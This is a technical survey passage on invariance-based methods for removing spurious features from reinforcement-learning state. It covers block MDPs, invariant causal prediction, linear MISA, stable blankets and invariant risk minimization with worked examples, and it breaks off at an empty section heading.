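# Using invariance across environments to remove spurious features from reinforcement-learning state

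## Background: states, nuisance features and environments

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The observation is often a camera image or a list of sensor readings, and much of it is irrelevant to the task. Agents often learn to rely on the irrelevant part and fail when it changes. One family of methods addresses this by training the agent on several versions of the task, called environments, in which the irrelevant features differ. These methods keep only the part of the observation that has the same relation to reward and future events in every environment.

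*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes in a kitchen. The task depends on where the dishes are and how dirty they are, not on the wallpaper, but a camera records the wallpaper too. Suppose a printed flower sits directly above the sink. A policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, can locate the sink by its shape or by the flower. Both methods earn the same reward until the wallpaper changes.

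In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) express the same ambiguity in linear algebra. Their agent observes two blocks, $W_c s$ and $W_\theta s$, which both re-encode one underlying state $s$. The matrix $W_c$ is the same in every level, while $W_\theta$ differs from level to level. With a single training level, a policy can put a share $\alpha$ of its weight on the first block and $1-\alpha$ on the second and act optimally for any $\alpha$, but only $\alpha = 1$ carries over to new levels. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot remove the level-specific part.

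They found the same thing in a real video game, *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with 47 training levels. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer still reached a training reward of 5,000, because the display changes as the level goes on. When they blacked out the display during training, mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

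Large pretrained models still have this problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a robot policy on one instruction filmed from camera position A and another filmed from position B. When given the second instruction with the camera at position A, the robot carried out the first. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) placed three to five irrelevant objects on the table in simulation, and one fine-tuned model's success rate on a stacking task fell from 94% to 61%. Their remedy relies on people marking the relevant regions of training images. Methods based on invariance require much less human input, because each piece of data needs only a label for the environment it came from.

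### The decision process and its hidden state

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. As Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, an MDP has a set of states $\mathcal S$, a set of actions $\mathcal A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the probabilities of what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing. The agent tries to maximise its expected return,

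$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

which is the sum of all rewards from time $t$ onwards, with later ones counting for less. Return and reward come apart in a way that matters for feature selection. A variable can have no influence on the present reward and still be essential, because it shapes the rewards to come.

The agent usually sees an observation $x$ rather than the latent state behind it. In the general case, called a partially observable MDP, one observation may not be enough to identify the state. For example, a still photograph of a swinging pole shows its angle but not its speed. Programmers often address this by giving the agent the last few frames together.

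In *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) rule out the ambiguity by assumption. Their block MDP has a finite set of latent states, a possibly infinite set of observations, and an emission function $q(x \mid s)$ that generates an observation from the current state. Each observation can come from exactly one state, so the observations fall into non-overlapping blocks, one per state, and a perfect decoding function from observation to state exists. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once an agent has a good decoder, the problem shrinks to an MDP with as many states as there are blocks, however many images the camera can produce. Du and colleagues concede that the assumption looks severe, but argue that efficient learning needs it if the reward may depend on the latent state in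 arbitrary ways.

Du and colleagues had one environment in mind. Zhang and colleagues extend the model to a family of environments that share the latent states, the actions, the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and the reward. Each environment $e$ has its own emission function, $x = q_e(s, \eta)$, where $\eta$ collects the nuisance variables: parts of the observation that affect neither the reward nor anything that leads to it. The one-state-per-observation rule now has to hold across the whole family:

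$$q_e(s,\eta) = q_{e'}(s',\eta') \;\Rightarrow\; s = s'.$$

This condition is stronger than it may look. For example, a distance sensor might read 5 when an object is 5 cm away in one environment and also when it is 7 cm away in another. If the agent gets only that reading, the same observation represents two different states and the condition fails. If the observation also includes a sound sensor, the condition holds and the agent can discard the faulty reading. The opposite problem arises when two environments produce observations with nothing in common, because experience in one may then be no help in the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore concentrate on emission functions that overlap in a structured way, for instance by listing the state variables and then the nuisance variables.

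The basic model also draws $\eta$ afresh at every time step, which is a poor description of clouds that drift or shadows that lengthen. In the relaxed block MDP the nuisance variables have dynamics of their own, and these differ between environments. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, gives a careful version of it. In terms of $s$ and $\eta$, the transition probabilities split into two factors:

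$$P_e(s', \eta' \mid s, \eta, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\; p_e(\eta' \mid s, \eta).$$

Only the second factor has the subscript $e$. The state may influence the next value of the nuisance variables, as when an arm casts a shadow, but the nuisance variables never influence the next state or the reward.

### Grouping observations that behave alike

What the agent needs is a function $\phi$ that maps observations to something simpler, keeping $s$ and dropping $\eta$. The theory of state abstraction offers a precise criterion. A model-irrelevance abstraction places two observations in the same group, $\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2)$, only if they satisfy two conditions for every action $a$. They have the same expected reward,

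$$R(x_1, a) = R(x_2, a),$$

and the same probability of moving to each group $G$,

$$\sum_{x' \in G} P(x' \mid x_1, a) = \sum_{x' \in G} P(x' \mid x_2, a).$$

Two images of the same dirty plates against different wallpaper can share a group even if they lead to different next images, as long as they lead to the same next group. Computer scientists call this relation between states bisimulation, and a model-irrelevance abstraction groups states by bisimulation. The requirement about the next group depends on the grouping itself, so one has to check a proposed grouping as a whole.

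In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compare five kinds of abstraction and report that the best policy on a model-preserving grouping of states is also the best policy in the original problem. The coarsest kind they consider preserves only the best action in each state and lacks this guarantee, so planning on it can produce a worse policy.

However, both conditions hold trivially if every observation has its own group, and that grouping keeps nuisance features such as the wallpaper. Lyle mostly fixes this by requiring the conditions to hold across environments. If $x_1$ occurs in environment $e_1$ and $x_2$ in $e_2$, and $\phi$ puts them in the same group, then $P_{e_1}(G \mid x_1, a)$ must equal $P_{e_2}(G \mid x_2, a)$ for every group $G$. For example, if a lamp blinks every second in one kitchen and every third second in the other, a grouping that tracks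 the lamp fails because the same image has different successors in the two kitchens. A grouping that tracks the lamp would still pass if the lamp behaved identically in both kitchens.

### Causes and interventions

The other half of the theory comes from causal inference. A structural causal model lists the variables of a system and gives, for each one, a function that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its ancestors are all the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to it.

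The difference matters in CartPole, a standard test problem in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cart's position and the pole's angle suffice to predict the reward. The two velocities do not enter the reward directly, but they determine the next position and angle, so they are ancestors of later rewards. An agent that kept only the parents of the reward would lose the velocities, which it needs to predict the return.

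Causal graphs are easier to find in reinforcement learning than in most statistics because the data are ordered in time. In Lyle's example, an agent can watch the rain start before the umbrellas open, while a predictor that works from a snapshot can only detect that the two occur together. In an MDP, variables at time $t$ can affect only the reward at time $t$ and the variables at time $t+1$, so each variable has few possible causal parents.

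An intervention changes the mechanism that generates one variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A do-intervention replaces the variable's function with a fixed value, as a randomised medical trial does when it assigns patients to treatment or control. A soft intervention alters the mechanism less drastically, for example by changing the distribution of the noise. Zhang and colleagues treat each environment as an intervention on a single variable in the observation, such as the wallpaper when the kitchen is redecorated.

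Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, build on what this implies for a target variable $Y$, such as the reward. Let $X_{S^*}$ be the full set of its direct causes. In every environment $e$,

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e),$$

where the function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ are the same in all environments, and the noise is independent of the causes. An intervention on some other variable rewrites that variable's line in the model. It does not touch the line for $Y$. So the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes stays fixed, even if the causes themselves take on quite different values. Economists call this property autonomy, and the causal literature also uses the word modularity. It is an assumption about how the world is put together, and in an application somebody has to judge whether moving from one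 kitchen to the next really leaves the target's mechanism alone.

The conditions are easy to break. A hidden variable that influences both $Y$ and its causes can break them, and an intervention on $Y$ itself or an incomplete set of causes does break them. Suppose $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$ with $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, and $X_2$ averages 0 in one environment and 3 in another. The distribution of $Y$ given both causes is the same in each environment, but its distribution given $X_1$ alone shifts by 3. Replacing a direct cause with an indirect one is also unsafe, because an intervention on the link between them can stop the indirect cause from affecting $Y$.

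Peters and colleagues reason that if the true causes give an invariant relation, one can search the data for invariant relations and treat them as candidate causal relations. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) does this with statistical tests on sets of variables, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) does it with a training objective for learned features.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

The literature uses "spurious" for several situations, some harder to deal with than others. In the mildest, a variable has no relation to reward. For example, in one of their simulations Zhang and colleagues give each environment a random background colour, which is unrelated to how fast the simulated animal runs. Strictly, the colour is a nuisance variable with no spurious relation to anything. It does damage because the network was trained on only one or two colours, and nothing in training stopped colour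 from affecting its output.

Other variables share a cause with the reward. In a three-variable simulation by Zhang and colleagues, $x_3$ at each step is the previous value of $x_2$ plus noise. The previous $x_2$ also determines the current $x_2$, on which the reward depends, so $x_3$ predicts the reward without influencing it. The clouds in *Sonic* seem to be another example, because the character's movement both earns the reward and makes the scenery scroll. If the agent observes the true causes exactly, such a variable adds no information, and enough varied data should in principle drive its weight to zero. The agent is more likely to rely on the variable when it observes the causes poorly. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues add noise to a true state variable in another experiment and leave its spurious copy clean.

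The common cause can also lie outside the observation. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, study unobserved confounders, hidden variables that make parts of the state move together in training and may behave differently later. In pooled robot data the hidden variable can be as mundane as which laboratory made the recording, since each has its own cameras and its own tasks. Xing and colleagues work out the size of the effect for two equally large datasets that have no camera positions and no tasks in common, assuming that the two factors are independent within each dataset. On a scale where 0 is independence and 1 is complete dependence, the association between camera and task in the pooled data is

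$$\frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety, measured as entropy in bits, of cameras and tasks within each dataset. With one camera position and one task per dataset, $C$ is 0 and the camera gives the task away completely. At $C = 4$ the association has dropped to one half.

The hardest case is a variable that is an effect of the target. Suppose $Y = X + \varepsilon$ with noise of variance 1, and a display shows $Z$, which equals $Y$ plus an error of variance 0.01. With normally distributed noise, the best prediction of $Y$ from $X$ and $Z$ puts a weight of about 0.99 on $Z$ and 0.01 on $X$. More data will not change this, because $Z$ carries information about $\varepsilon$ that $X$ does not. If the display sticks at zero in the next environment, the prediction is nearly worthless. Lyle's graph allows an arrow from the reward to later nuisance variables, but the thesis concentrates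 on dependencies among parts of the state.

The evidence does not cover these cases evenly. The theory of Peters and colleagues applies to all of them as long as no intervention or hidden variable affects the target. The proofs for block MDPs deal mainly with unrelated variables and with those that depend on the state, and Zhang and colleagues add the same two kinds in their controlled experiments. Xing and colleagues, who vary the training data without any invariance term, study a common cause created by the way the data were assembled. On physical robots, background and camera position can be unrelated to the task or tied to it by the recording set-up. Medical records can contain all three kinds, and usually nobody knows the full causal graph.

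### How many environments, and causes or correlates?

It is unclear how many environments these methods need. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ordinary agents needed many thousands of environments before they could handle new ones. That is feasible for computer-generated game levels but not for kitchens or hospitals. The number of environments may also be the wrong measure. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of shortcuts in robot policies, notes that more data helps only when it adds relevant variation, so a hundred kitchens with the same wallpaper would do little for the dishwashing robot.

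A feature kept because its relation to reward held steady in every training environment may cause the reward, or it may only correlate with the reward in a way that none of those environments changed. For example, the tap may have been to the left of the sink in every kitchen where the robot was trained.

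## Selecting state variables by testing for invariance

When the observation is already a short list of meaningful numbers, such as positions, speeds and sensor readings, removing spurious features means choosing which entries to keep. Peters and colleagues designed invariant causal prediction (ICP) to make this choice for one target variable, using data with no agent or time steps. Zhang and colleagues apply ICP to reinforcement learning by running it repeatedly, first with the reward as the target and then with the variables that influence the reward.

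### The ICP procedure

ICP goes through every subset $S$ of the candidate variables, including the empty set, and tests whether the target $Y$ has the same relation to that subset in all environments. In the linear version, the hypothesis is that one list of coefficients $\gamma$, equal to zero outside $S$, and one noise distribution $F$ fit every environment $e$:

$$Y^e = X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_S.$$

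The full equation also has a constant term. The regression line and the scatter around it must be the same in every environment. For the empty set, the hypothesis is that $Y$ has the same distribution in every environment.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests. The more rigorous one leaves out each environment in turn, fits a linear regression to the data from all the others, and uses it to predict the target in the one left out. If the hypothesis holds, the prediction errors should be about as large as the noise in the fitted data would suggest. An F-test gives a p-value for any excess error, and the procedure rejects $S$ if the p-value for any environment is below $\alpha/|\mathcal E|$, where $\alpha$ is the user's chosen error rate, often 5%, and $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments.

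The faster test fits a single regression to the pooled data and examines the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted values. A t-test compares their mean in each environment with their mean in the other environments, and an F-test does the same for their variance. The test is approximate because it ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

Usually several subsets survive. ICP returns the variables that belong to all of them:

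$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

Peters and colleagues give an example from yeast genetics. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in experiments where biologists had deleted some other gene than in normal cells, so the empty set fails the test. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only YPL273W passes. ICP then returns YPL273W if every accepted set contains it, and nothing otherwise.

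The procedure comes with a guarantee. If $S^*$ is the set of the target's direct causes, and the conditions from the previous section hold, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

If the test accepts $S^*$, then $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection contains only variables in $S^*$. A valid test wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Errors on other subsets don't affect this proof, so the user doesn't have to correct $\alpha$ for the number of subsets.

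However, the guarantee rules out only false inclusions, so an empty answer always satisfies it. With a single environment, the answer should always be empty because there is no second distribution to compare. Adding environments can reveal more of the direct causes. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify all of them under certain conditions, for instance if, for each variable other than the target, some environment intervenes on that variable alone.

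The environment labels can be crude. The user needs to know which kitchen each observation came from, but not what differs between the kitchens. The guarantee still holds if two kitchens are merged under one label, although ICP may then miss causes it would otherwise have found. The user can also split the data from one kitchen into artificial environments, say by time of day, as long as the splitting variable is not an effect of the target.

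### From the reward back to its ancestors

An agent needs more than the direct causes of the reward, because it is trying to maximise the return. Linear MISA, the simpler of the two methods by Zhang and colleagues, therefore applies ICP recursively to a store of past transitions, each labelled with its environment:

1. Run ICP with the reward as the target and the current variables as candidates.
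2. Add the variables that ICP returns to the set $S$.
3. For each newly added variable, run ICP again with its value at the next time step as the target.
4. Continue until no run produces a variable that is not already in $S$.

In cart-pole, the first run should return the cart's position and the pole's angle. Running ICP on those two should then add the two velocities. Runs on the two velocities lead back to variables already in the set, and the method stops with all four. (The real equations of motion contain sines and cosines of the angle, so a linear test can only approximate them.)

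Stopping after the first run would leave out the velocities. The grouping would then fail the second condition for a model-irrelevance abstraction, because two moments with the same position and angle can lead to different next angles, depending on which way the pole is swinging.

Let $S$ be the full set of the reward's ancestors, and let $\phi_S(x) = [x]_S$ be the function that keeps only those variables. Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues states that $\phi_S$ is a model-irrelevance abstraction in every environment of the family. The theorem assumes a block MDP in which each environment comes from an intervention on a single observed variable. It also assumes that the variables at the next time step are independent of each other given the current observation.

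The proof uses the fact that $S$ contains all the parents of its members. The reward depends only on variables in $S$, so two observations that agree on $S$ have the same expected reward. The next values of the variables in $S$ also depend only on the current values in $S$ and the action, so the two observations have the same probability of moving to each group. The probabilities of the other variables sum to one in every environment, so they drop out of the calculation.

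The independence assumption is stronger than the Markov property. Lyle gives the example of two variables that both take their value from the same coin flip at every step. The process is Markov, but they remain correlated given the past, and a causal graph containing only those two variables cannot represent that correlation.

Linear MISA takes the union of many ICP runs, so each run needs a stricter significance level. With $n$ observed variables, Zhang and colleagues use $\alpha/n$ for each run, which keeps the probability of including any non-ancestor to at most $\alpha$. If the method includes a non-ancestor, the first error must have occurred in a run on the reward or on one of its true ancestors. When a non-ancestor exists, at most $n-1$ variables are ancestors, so there are at most $n$ such runs, and their error probabilities sum to at most $\alpha$.

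The published pseudocode contains an error, which Lyle's thesis repeats. The pseudocode adds new variables to $S$ and then skips any variable already in $S$, so a literal implementation stops at the direct causes of the reward. The accompanying text makes clear that the recursion should continue. Keeping a separate list of examined variables fixes this.

A more serious difficulty is that Theorem 1 requires $S$ to contain all the ancestors, whereas ICP guarantees only, with the chosen confidence, that $S$ contains nothing else. If one run of ICP returns no variables, linear MISA also misses everything further up that branch of the graph. In cart-pole, an output of position and angle alone would satisfy ICP's guarantee but be nearly useless for balancing the pole.

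ICP is also likely to return no variables in the setting the theorem describes. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues require that the interventions act only on variables that are not ancestors of the reward, because otherwise the environments would not share the same latent dynamics. But if the ancestors are unchanged and the agent behaves the same way in every environment, the reward has the same distribution in all of them, so the empty set passes the test and ICP returns nothing.

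Lyle recognises the conflict and suggests two ways around it. One is to include training environments that intervene on the ancestors, use them to select variables, and then train the agent on environments that satisfy the block MDP assumption. When Zhang and colleagues tested linear MISA, they altered the noise on every variable, including the ancestors. The other is to change the last step of ICP so that it returns the largest invariant set instead of the intersection.

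### A sensor and a rescaled copy

A small example, simplified from a cart-pole experiment by Zhang and colleagues, shows how much depends on that last step. The target is a state variable $s$ with mean 0 and variance 1, which the agent cannot observe directly. The agent observes a sensor reading $x = s + \nu$, where the noise $\nu$ has variance 0.01, and a noiseless scaled copy $z = ks$. The multiplier $k$ is 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 3 at test.

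Consider a linear predictor $\hat s = ax + bz$. Its error is $(1 - a - kb)s - a\nu$, so its expected squared error is

$$E_k(a,b) = (1 - a - kb)^2 + 0.01\,a^2.$$

A predictor fitted only on the first environment sets $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, because the copy is a perfect measurement there and the sensor is not. Its training error is zero, but at test it predicts $3s$ and its squared error is $(1-3)^2 = 4$. This is four times the error of always predicting zero.

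Pooled training minimises the average of $E_1$ and $E_2$. For any given $a$, the best weight on the copy is $b = 0.6(1-a)$. Substituting this leaves

$$0.1\,(1-a)^2 + 0.01\,a^2,$$

which is smallest at $a = 10/11 \approx 0.909$, with $b \approx 0.055$. The test error is then

$$(1 - 0.909 - 3 \times 0.0545)^2 + 0.01 \times 0.909^2 \approx 0.0053 + 0.0083 = 0.0136.$$

With the sensor alone, the best weight is $1/1.01 \approx 0.990$ and the error is $0.01/1.01 \approx 0.0099$, whatever the value of $k$.

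Pooling the two environments therefore removes nearly all of the damage without any test of invariance. Dropping the copy reduces the remaining error by about a quarter. The pooled predictor does slightly better than the sensor alone if the multiplier at test is between roughly 0.9 and 2.4, because the copy carries some information in that range. It does much worse if the multiplier is far outside the training range, with an error of about 0.21 at $k = 10$. The difference is also larger with a noisier sensor. If the sensor noise had variance 0.1, the errors at $k = 3$ would be 0.185 for pooled training and 0.091 for the sensor alone.

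Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a more general result about copies of this kind, where the multiplier varies randomly across environments and the copy is noisy. If the multipliers average zero, pooled training has an average test error at least as large as that of a regression on the invariant set. If their average is not zero, as here, the proof needs the multipliers to vary enough relative to that average.

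With two observed variables there are four subsets to test:

| Variables in the set | Best weights, environment 1 | Best weights, environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | yes |
| sensor | 0.990 | 0.990 | yes |
| copy | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| sensor and copy | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 | no |

The empty set passes the invariance test because $s$ has variance 1 in both environments. Its intersection with the set containing the sensor is empty, so ICP keeps no variables. This is causally correct, since the sensor reading and the copy are both effects of $s$ and the agent observes none of the causes of $s$. But the empty set is useless for prediction, because the best prediction without any variables has an error of 1.0, about a hundred times the error with the sensor. A rule that picks the most predictive invariant set would keep the sensor and drop the copy.

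That result depends on the test being able to reject the set with both variables. The careful version of the test rejects it easily, since a regression fitted in the first environment predicts $2s$ in the second. The faster version compares the residuals of the pooled regression, whose variances are 0.0096 and 0.0086 in the two environments. At the 5% level, with the corrections that Peters and colleagues prescribe, this version would need about 2,000 observations from each environment to have an even chance of detecting the difference. With less data, both variables would probably pass together. Their training error is 0.0091, against 0.0099 for the sensor alone, so the rule that picks the most predictive set would select them and produce the pooled predictor.

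The example also relies on $s$ having the same variance in both environments. Suppose it had variance 4 in the second, perhaps because the agent moved around more there. The empty set would then fail the test. The best weight on the sensor would change only from 0.990 to 0.998, too little to detect with a few thousand observations, so the sensor would probably still pass. ICP would then return the sensor as a cause of the state, although it is an effect. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it excludes interventions on the target, but an agent could easily cause such an intervention by changing its behaviour between environments.

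### Intersection or most predictive set

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proposed an algorithm that tests each subset of variables much as the fast version of ICP does, then selects the accepted subset with the smallest error on held-out training data. They wanted to predict well in a new environment, which they describe as fundamentally different from searching for causes. For example, if all the training environments are identical, ICP returns the empty set, while their algorithm returns every variable that helps prediction.

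Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations with three causes of the target and three other variables that depended on it. When the training environments were identical, the algorithm selected all six variables. When some of the non-causal variables had different mechanisms in different environments, it excluded those in a large share of 100 repetitions and usually kept the others. They conclude that the algorithm can exclude only variables whose distribution shifts during training. It would therefore keep a tap that was always to the left of the sink in the training environments.

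Lowering the significance level $\alpha$ gives ICP more protection against false causes, but it makes the most-predictive rule more likely to keep spurious features. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the test accepts every subset and this rule becomes pooled training. When $\alpha$ is high, the test rejects nearly every subset.

According to *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026), the rule finds the target's "stable blanket" when it has unlimited data and environments that cover all the interventions that can occur later. The stable blanket contains the target's parents, its stable children, and the other parents of those children. A child is stable if no intervention acts on it or on any of its ancestors that are also children of the target. In the worked example, the sensor is a stable child and the copy is not, so the stable blanket contains only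 the sensor.

Kühne and colleagues prove that, in every environment, the best predictor based on the stable blanket has an error no larger than that of the best predictor based on the parents. This makes sense because the stable children carry extra information about the target's noise, and by assumption their mechanisms never change.

Kühne and colleagues also tried the approach on a physical light tunnel, in which a lamp of adjustable colour shines on three pairs of sensors. The target was a yes-or-no variable computed from one reading of the first pair, and the interventions affected the third pair. With three training environments, a variant of the most predictive rule selected the lamp's colour settings and the second pair of sensors. The second pair doesn't cause the first pair's readings, but they suspect that background light reaches all three pairs. Including the second pair still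 gave a lower error than using the colour settings alone. Unlike a predictor that used every sensor, the resulting predictor also remained accurate when an opponent chose the test environment to push its predictions down.

So the more useful rule gives up the claim to find causes. It deliberately keeps stable correlates, and the only evidence that they will remain stable is their stability in training. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues say that one can test from the data whether a set is invariant across the training environments, but not whether it will be invariant in the next one. If several sets pass the test and only some will remain invariant, the training data cannot show which.

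They do prove that a predictor based on an invariant set has the smallest possible worst-case error over all test distributions that preserve the target's relation to that set. But as Kühne and colleagues point out, the collection of test distributions depends on the set. The theorem applies to both the sensor and the empty set in the worked example, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

For a fixed collection of interventions, Kühne and colleagues show that the stable blanket is optimal in the worst case if the interventions are strong enough to remove the information in the unstable variables. Otherwise it can exclude useful predictors. In their counterexample, $Y$ is a fair coin flip and $X_2$ is a binary effect of $Y$ whose mechanism varies between environments. A third variable, $X_1$, equals $Y$, except that when $X_2$ is 1 it is flipped with probability $p$. No non-empty set is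 guaranteed to be invariant, so the stable blanket is empty and the expected squared error is 0.25. Yet a predictor that uses $X_1$ has an error of at most $p(1-p)$ in every environment, which is 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1.

*Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) offers a third option for someone who wants all the ancestors of a target. It takes the union of the minimally invariant sets, which are the invariant sets that stop being invariant if any variable is removed. Suppose the environment acts on $X_1$, which causes $X_2$, and so on through $X_d$, which causes $Y$. Each variable in this chain is an invariant set on its own. With two or more variables, the intersection of these sets is empty, so ICP finds nothing, but their union is the whole chain. The method could in principle replace linear MISA's repeated runs on a single target. It doesn't help when the empty set is invariant, as in the worked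 example, because the empty set is then the only minimally invariant set.

The intersection seems the wrong choice in most cases for an agent that has to act. Omitting velocity from the state ruins control in every environment, whereas including a stable correlate does harm only if its mechanism changes later. The intersection is better suited to a scientist who wants to know what causes the reward and can accept a partial answer.

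### The cost of the search

All of these methods have to search through subsets of the variables, and $n$ variables have $2^n$ subsets. Linear MISA may repeat the search for the reward and for every variable it finds. In the experiments of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, a full search took 0.067 seconds with 6 variables and 1.57 seconds with 10. At the same speed per subset, 30 variables would take about 19 days.

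Several shortcuts can reduce the number of subsets to test. ICP can test the empty set first and stop if it passes, since the intersection of the accepted sets is then empty. A user who assumes that the target has at most $m$ direct causes needs to test only subsets up to that size, and the number of these grows like $n^m$. The user can also discard variables with no predictive value beforehand, for instance with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. If this step keeps all the true causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the overall guarantee weakens from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also tried a greedy search that adds or removes one variable at a time. It handled 30 variables in 1.21 seconds, but it has no theoretical guarantee.

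A clever algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, even in the simplest case of two environments and linear relations, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the number of variables. The result still holds when the environments differ enough to determine the right answer uniquely. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes exact knowledge of the variances and covariances.

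Gu and colleagues respond by relaxing the problem. Their method fits a regression to the pooled data and adds a penalty on each variable, which is larger if including that variable can make the predictions differ between environments. The result is the same as pooled training when there is no penalty and, under further assumptions about the structure of the data, the invariant solution when the penalty is strong. They argue that an intermediate penalty can be preferable. For example, if cows stand on grass in 95% of the photographs from one environment and 70% from another, the background is a spurious feature, but a classifier that ignores it loses accuracy wherever most cows still stand on grass.

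Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that linear MISA is impractical for observations with many variables. Even a faster search would not work on image pixels, because the sink appears at different pixels when the camera moves, so no fixed subset of them represents its position. The agent first has to construct variables from the pixels and then select among those variables.

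## Learning an invariant encoder from raw observations

An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a raw observation into a shorter list of numbers called features. Images need an encoder partly because individual pixels are poor candidates for causes. A dirty plate affects both the reward and the colour of some pixels, but the pixels don't affect the reward. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call it awkward to assume a meaningful causal graph over pixels, and instead look for features whose relation to the target is the same in every environment.

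### Invariant risk minimization

Let $\phi$ be the encoder, $w$ a predictor that works on its features, and $R^e$ the average prediction error, or risk, in environment $e$. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the problem

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires the shared predictor to do at least as well in each environment as any predictor trained on the same features for that environment alone. Learning the encoder is a bilevel optimization problem, because checking a candidate encoder means training a separate predictor in each environment.

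With squared error, the constraint holds when the average of the target $Y$, given the features, is the same in every environment where those feature values occur. ICP also requires the scatter around the prediction to be the same. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cause $X_1$ of variance $\sigma^2$, a target $Y$ equal to $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A regression on both variables gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ weights of 0.091 and 0.909 in the first environment and 0.048 and 0.952 in the second. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. IRM therefore accepts $X_1$, while ICP would reject it because the noise variance doubles.

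Among the encoders that satisfy the constraint, IRM selects the one with the lowest training risk. Like the rule that picks the most predictive invariant set, it will therefore keep a correlate that is stable across the training environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that a neural network can minimise by gradient descent. They let $\phi$ output the prediction itself and fix the predictor on top at multiplication by $w = 1$. If some other multiplier would lower the risk in environment $e$, the risk has a non-zero slope at $w = 1$. The practical objective, IRMv1, penalises the square of that slope:

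$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{e} \left( R^e(\phi) + \lambda \left| \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w\phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right|^2 \right).$$

If the risk is half the mean squared error, the slope is $\mathbb E_e[(\phi(X) - Y)\,\phi(X)]$.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" first considers a more obvious penalty, the squared distance between $w$ and the best regression weights in each environment. In the paper's example, this penalty jumps where the weight on $X_2$ reaches zero and shrinks towards zero as that weight becomes very large. Gradient descent could therefore move away from the invariant solution.

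$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives pooled training. In the previous section's example of a sensor and its rescaled copy, pooled training put a weight of 0.909 on the sensor and 0.055 on the copy. This gives a slope of about $-0.027$ in the first environment, where the predictions are slightly too small, and $+0.027$ in the second, where they are slightly too large. The slopes cancel in the pooled risk, but the penalty adds their squares. The sensor alone, with a weight of 0.990, has a slope of zero in both environments. Its total training risk is 0.0008 higher, but the pooled predictor has a penalty of $0.0014\lambda$, so the sensor alone scores better once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.56. For any finite $\lambda$, the best solution still puts some weight on the copy, and this weight approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows.

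Three solutions besides the sensor have zero slope in both environments: predicting zero, a mixture with weights of 1.889 and $-0.926$, and a mixture with weights of $-0.971$ and 0.981. Each mixture predicts well in one environment and hardly at all in the other. The mixtures are not a problem here because their average squared error is 0.5, about fifty times that of the sensor.

### A two-bit example in which the penalty fails

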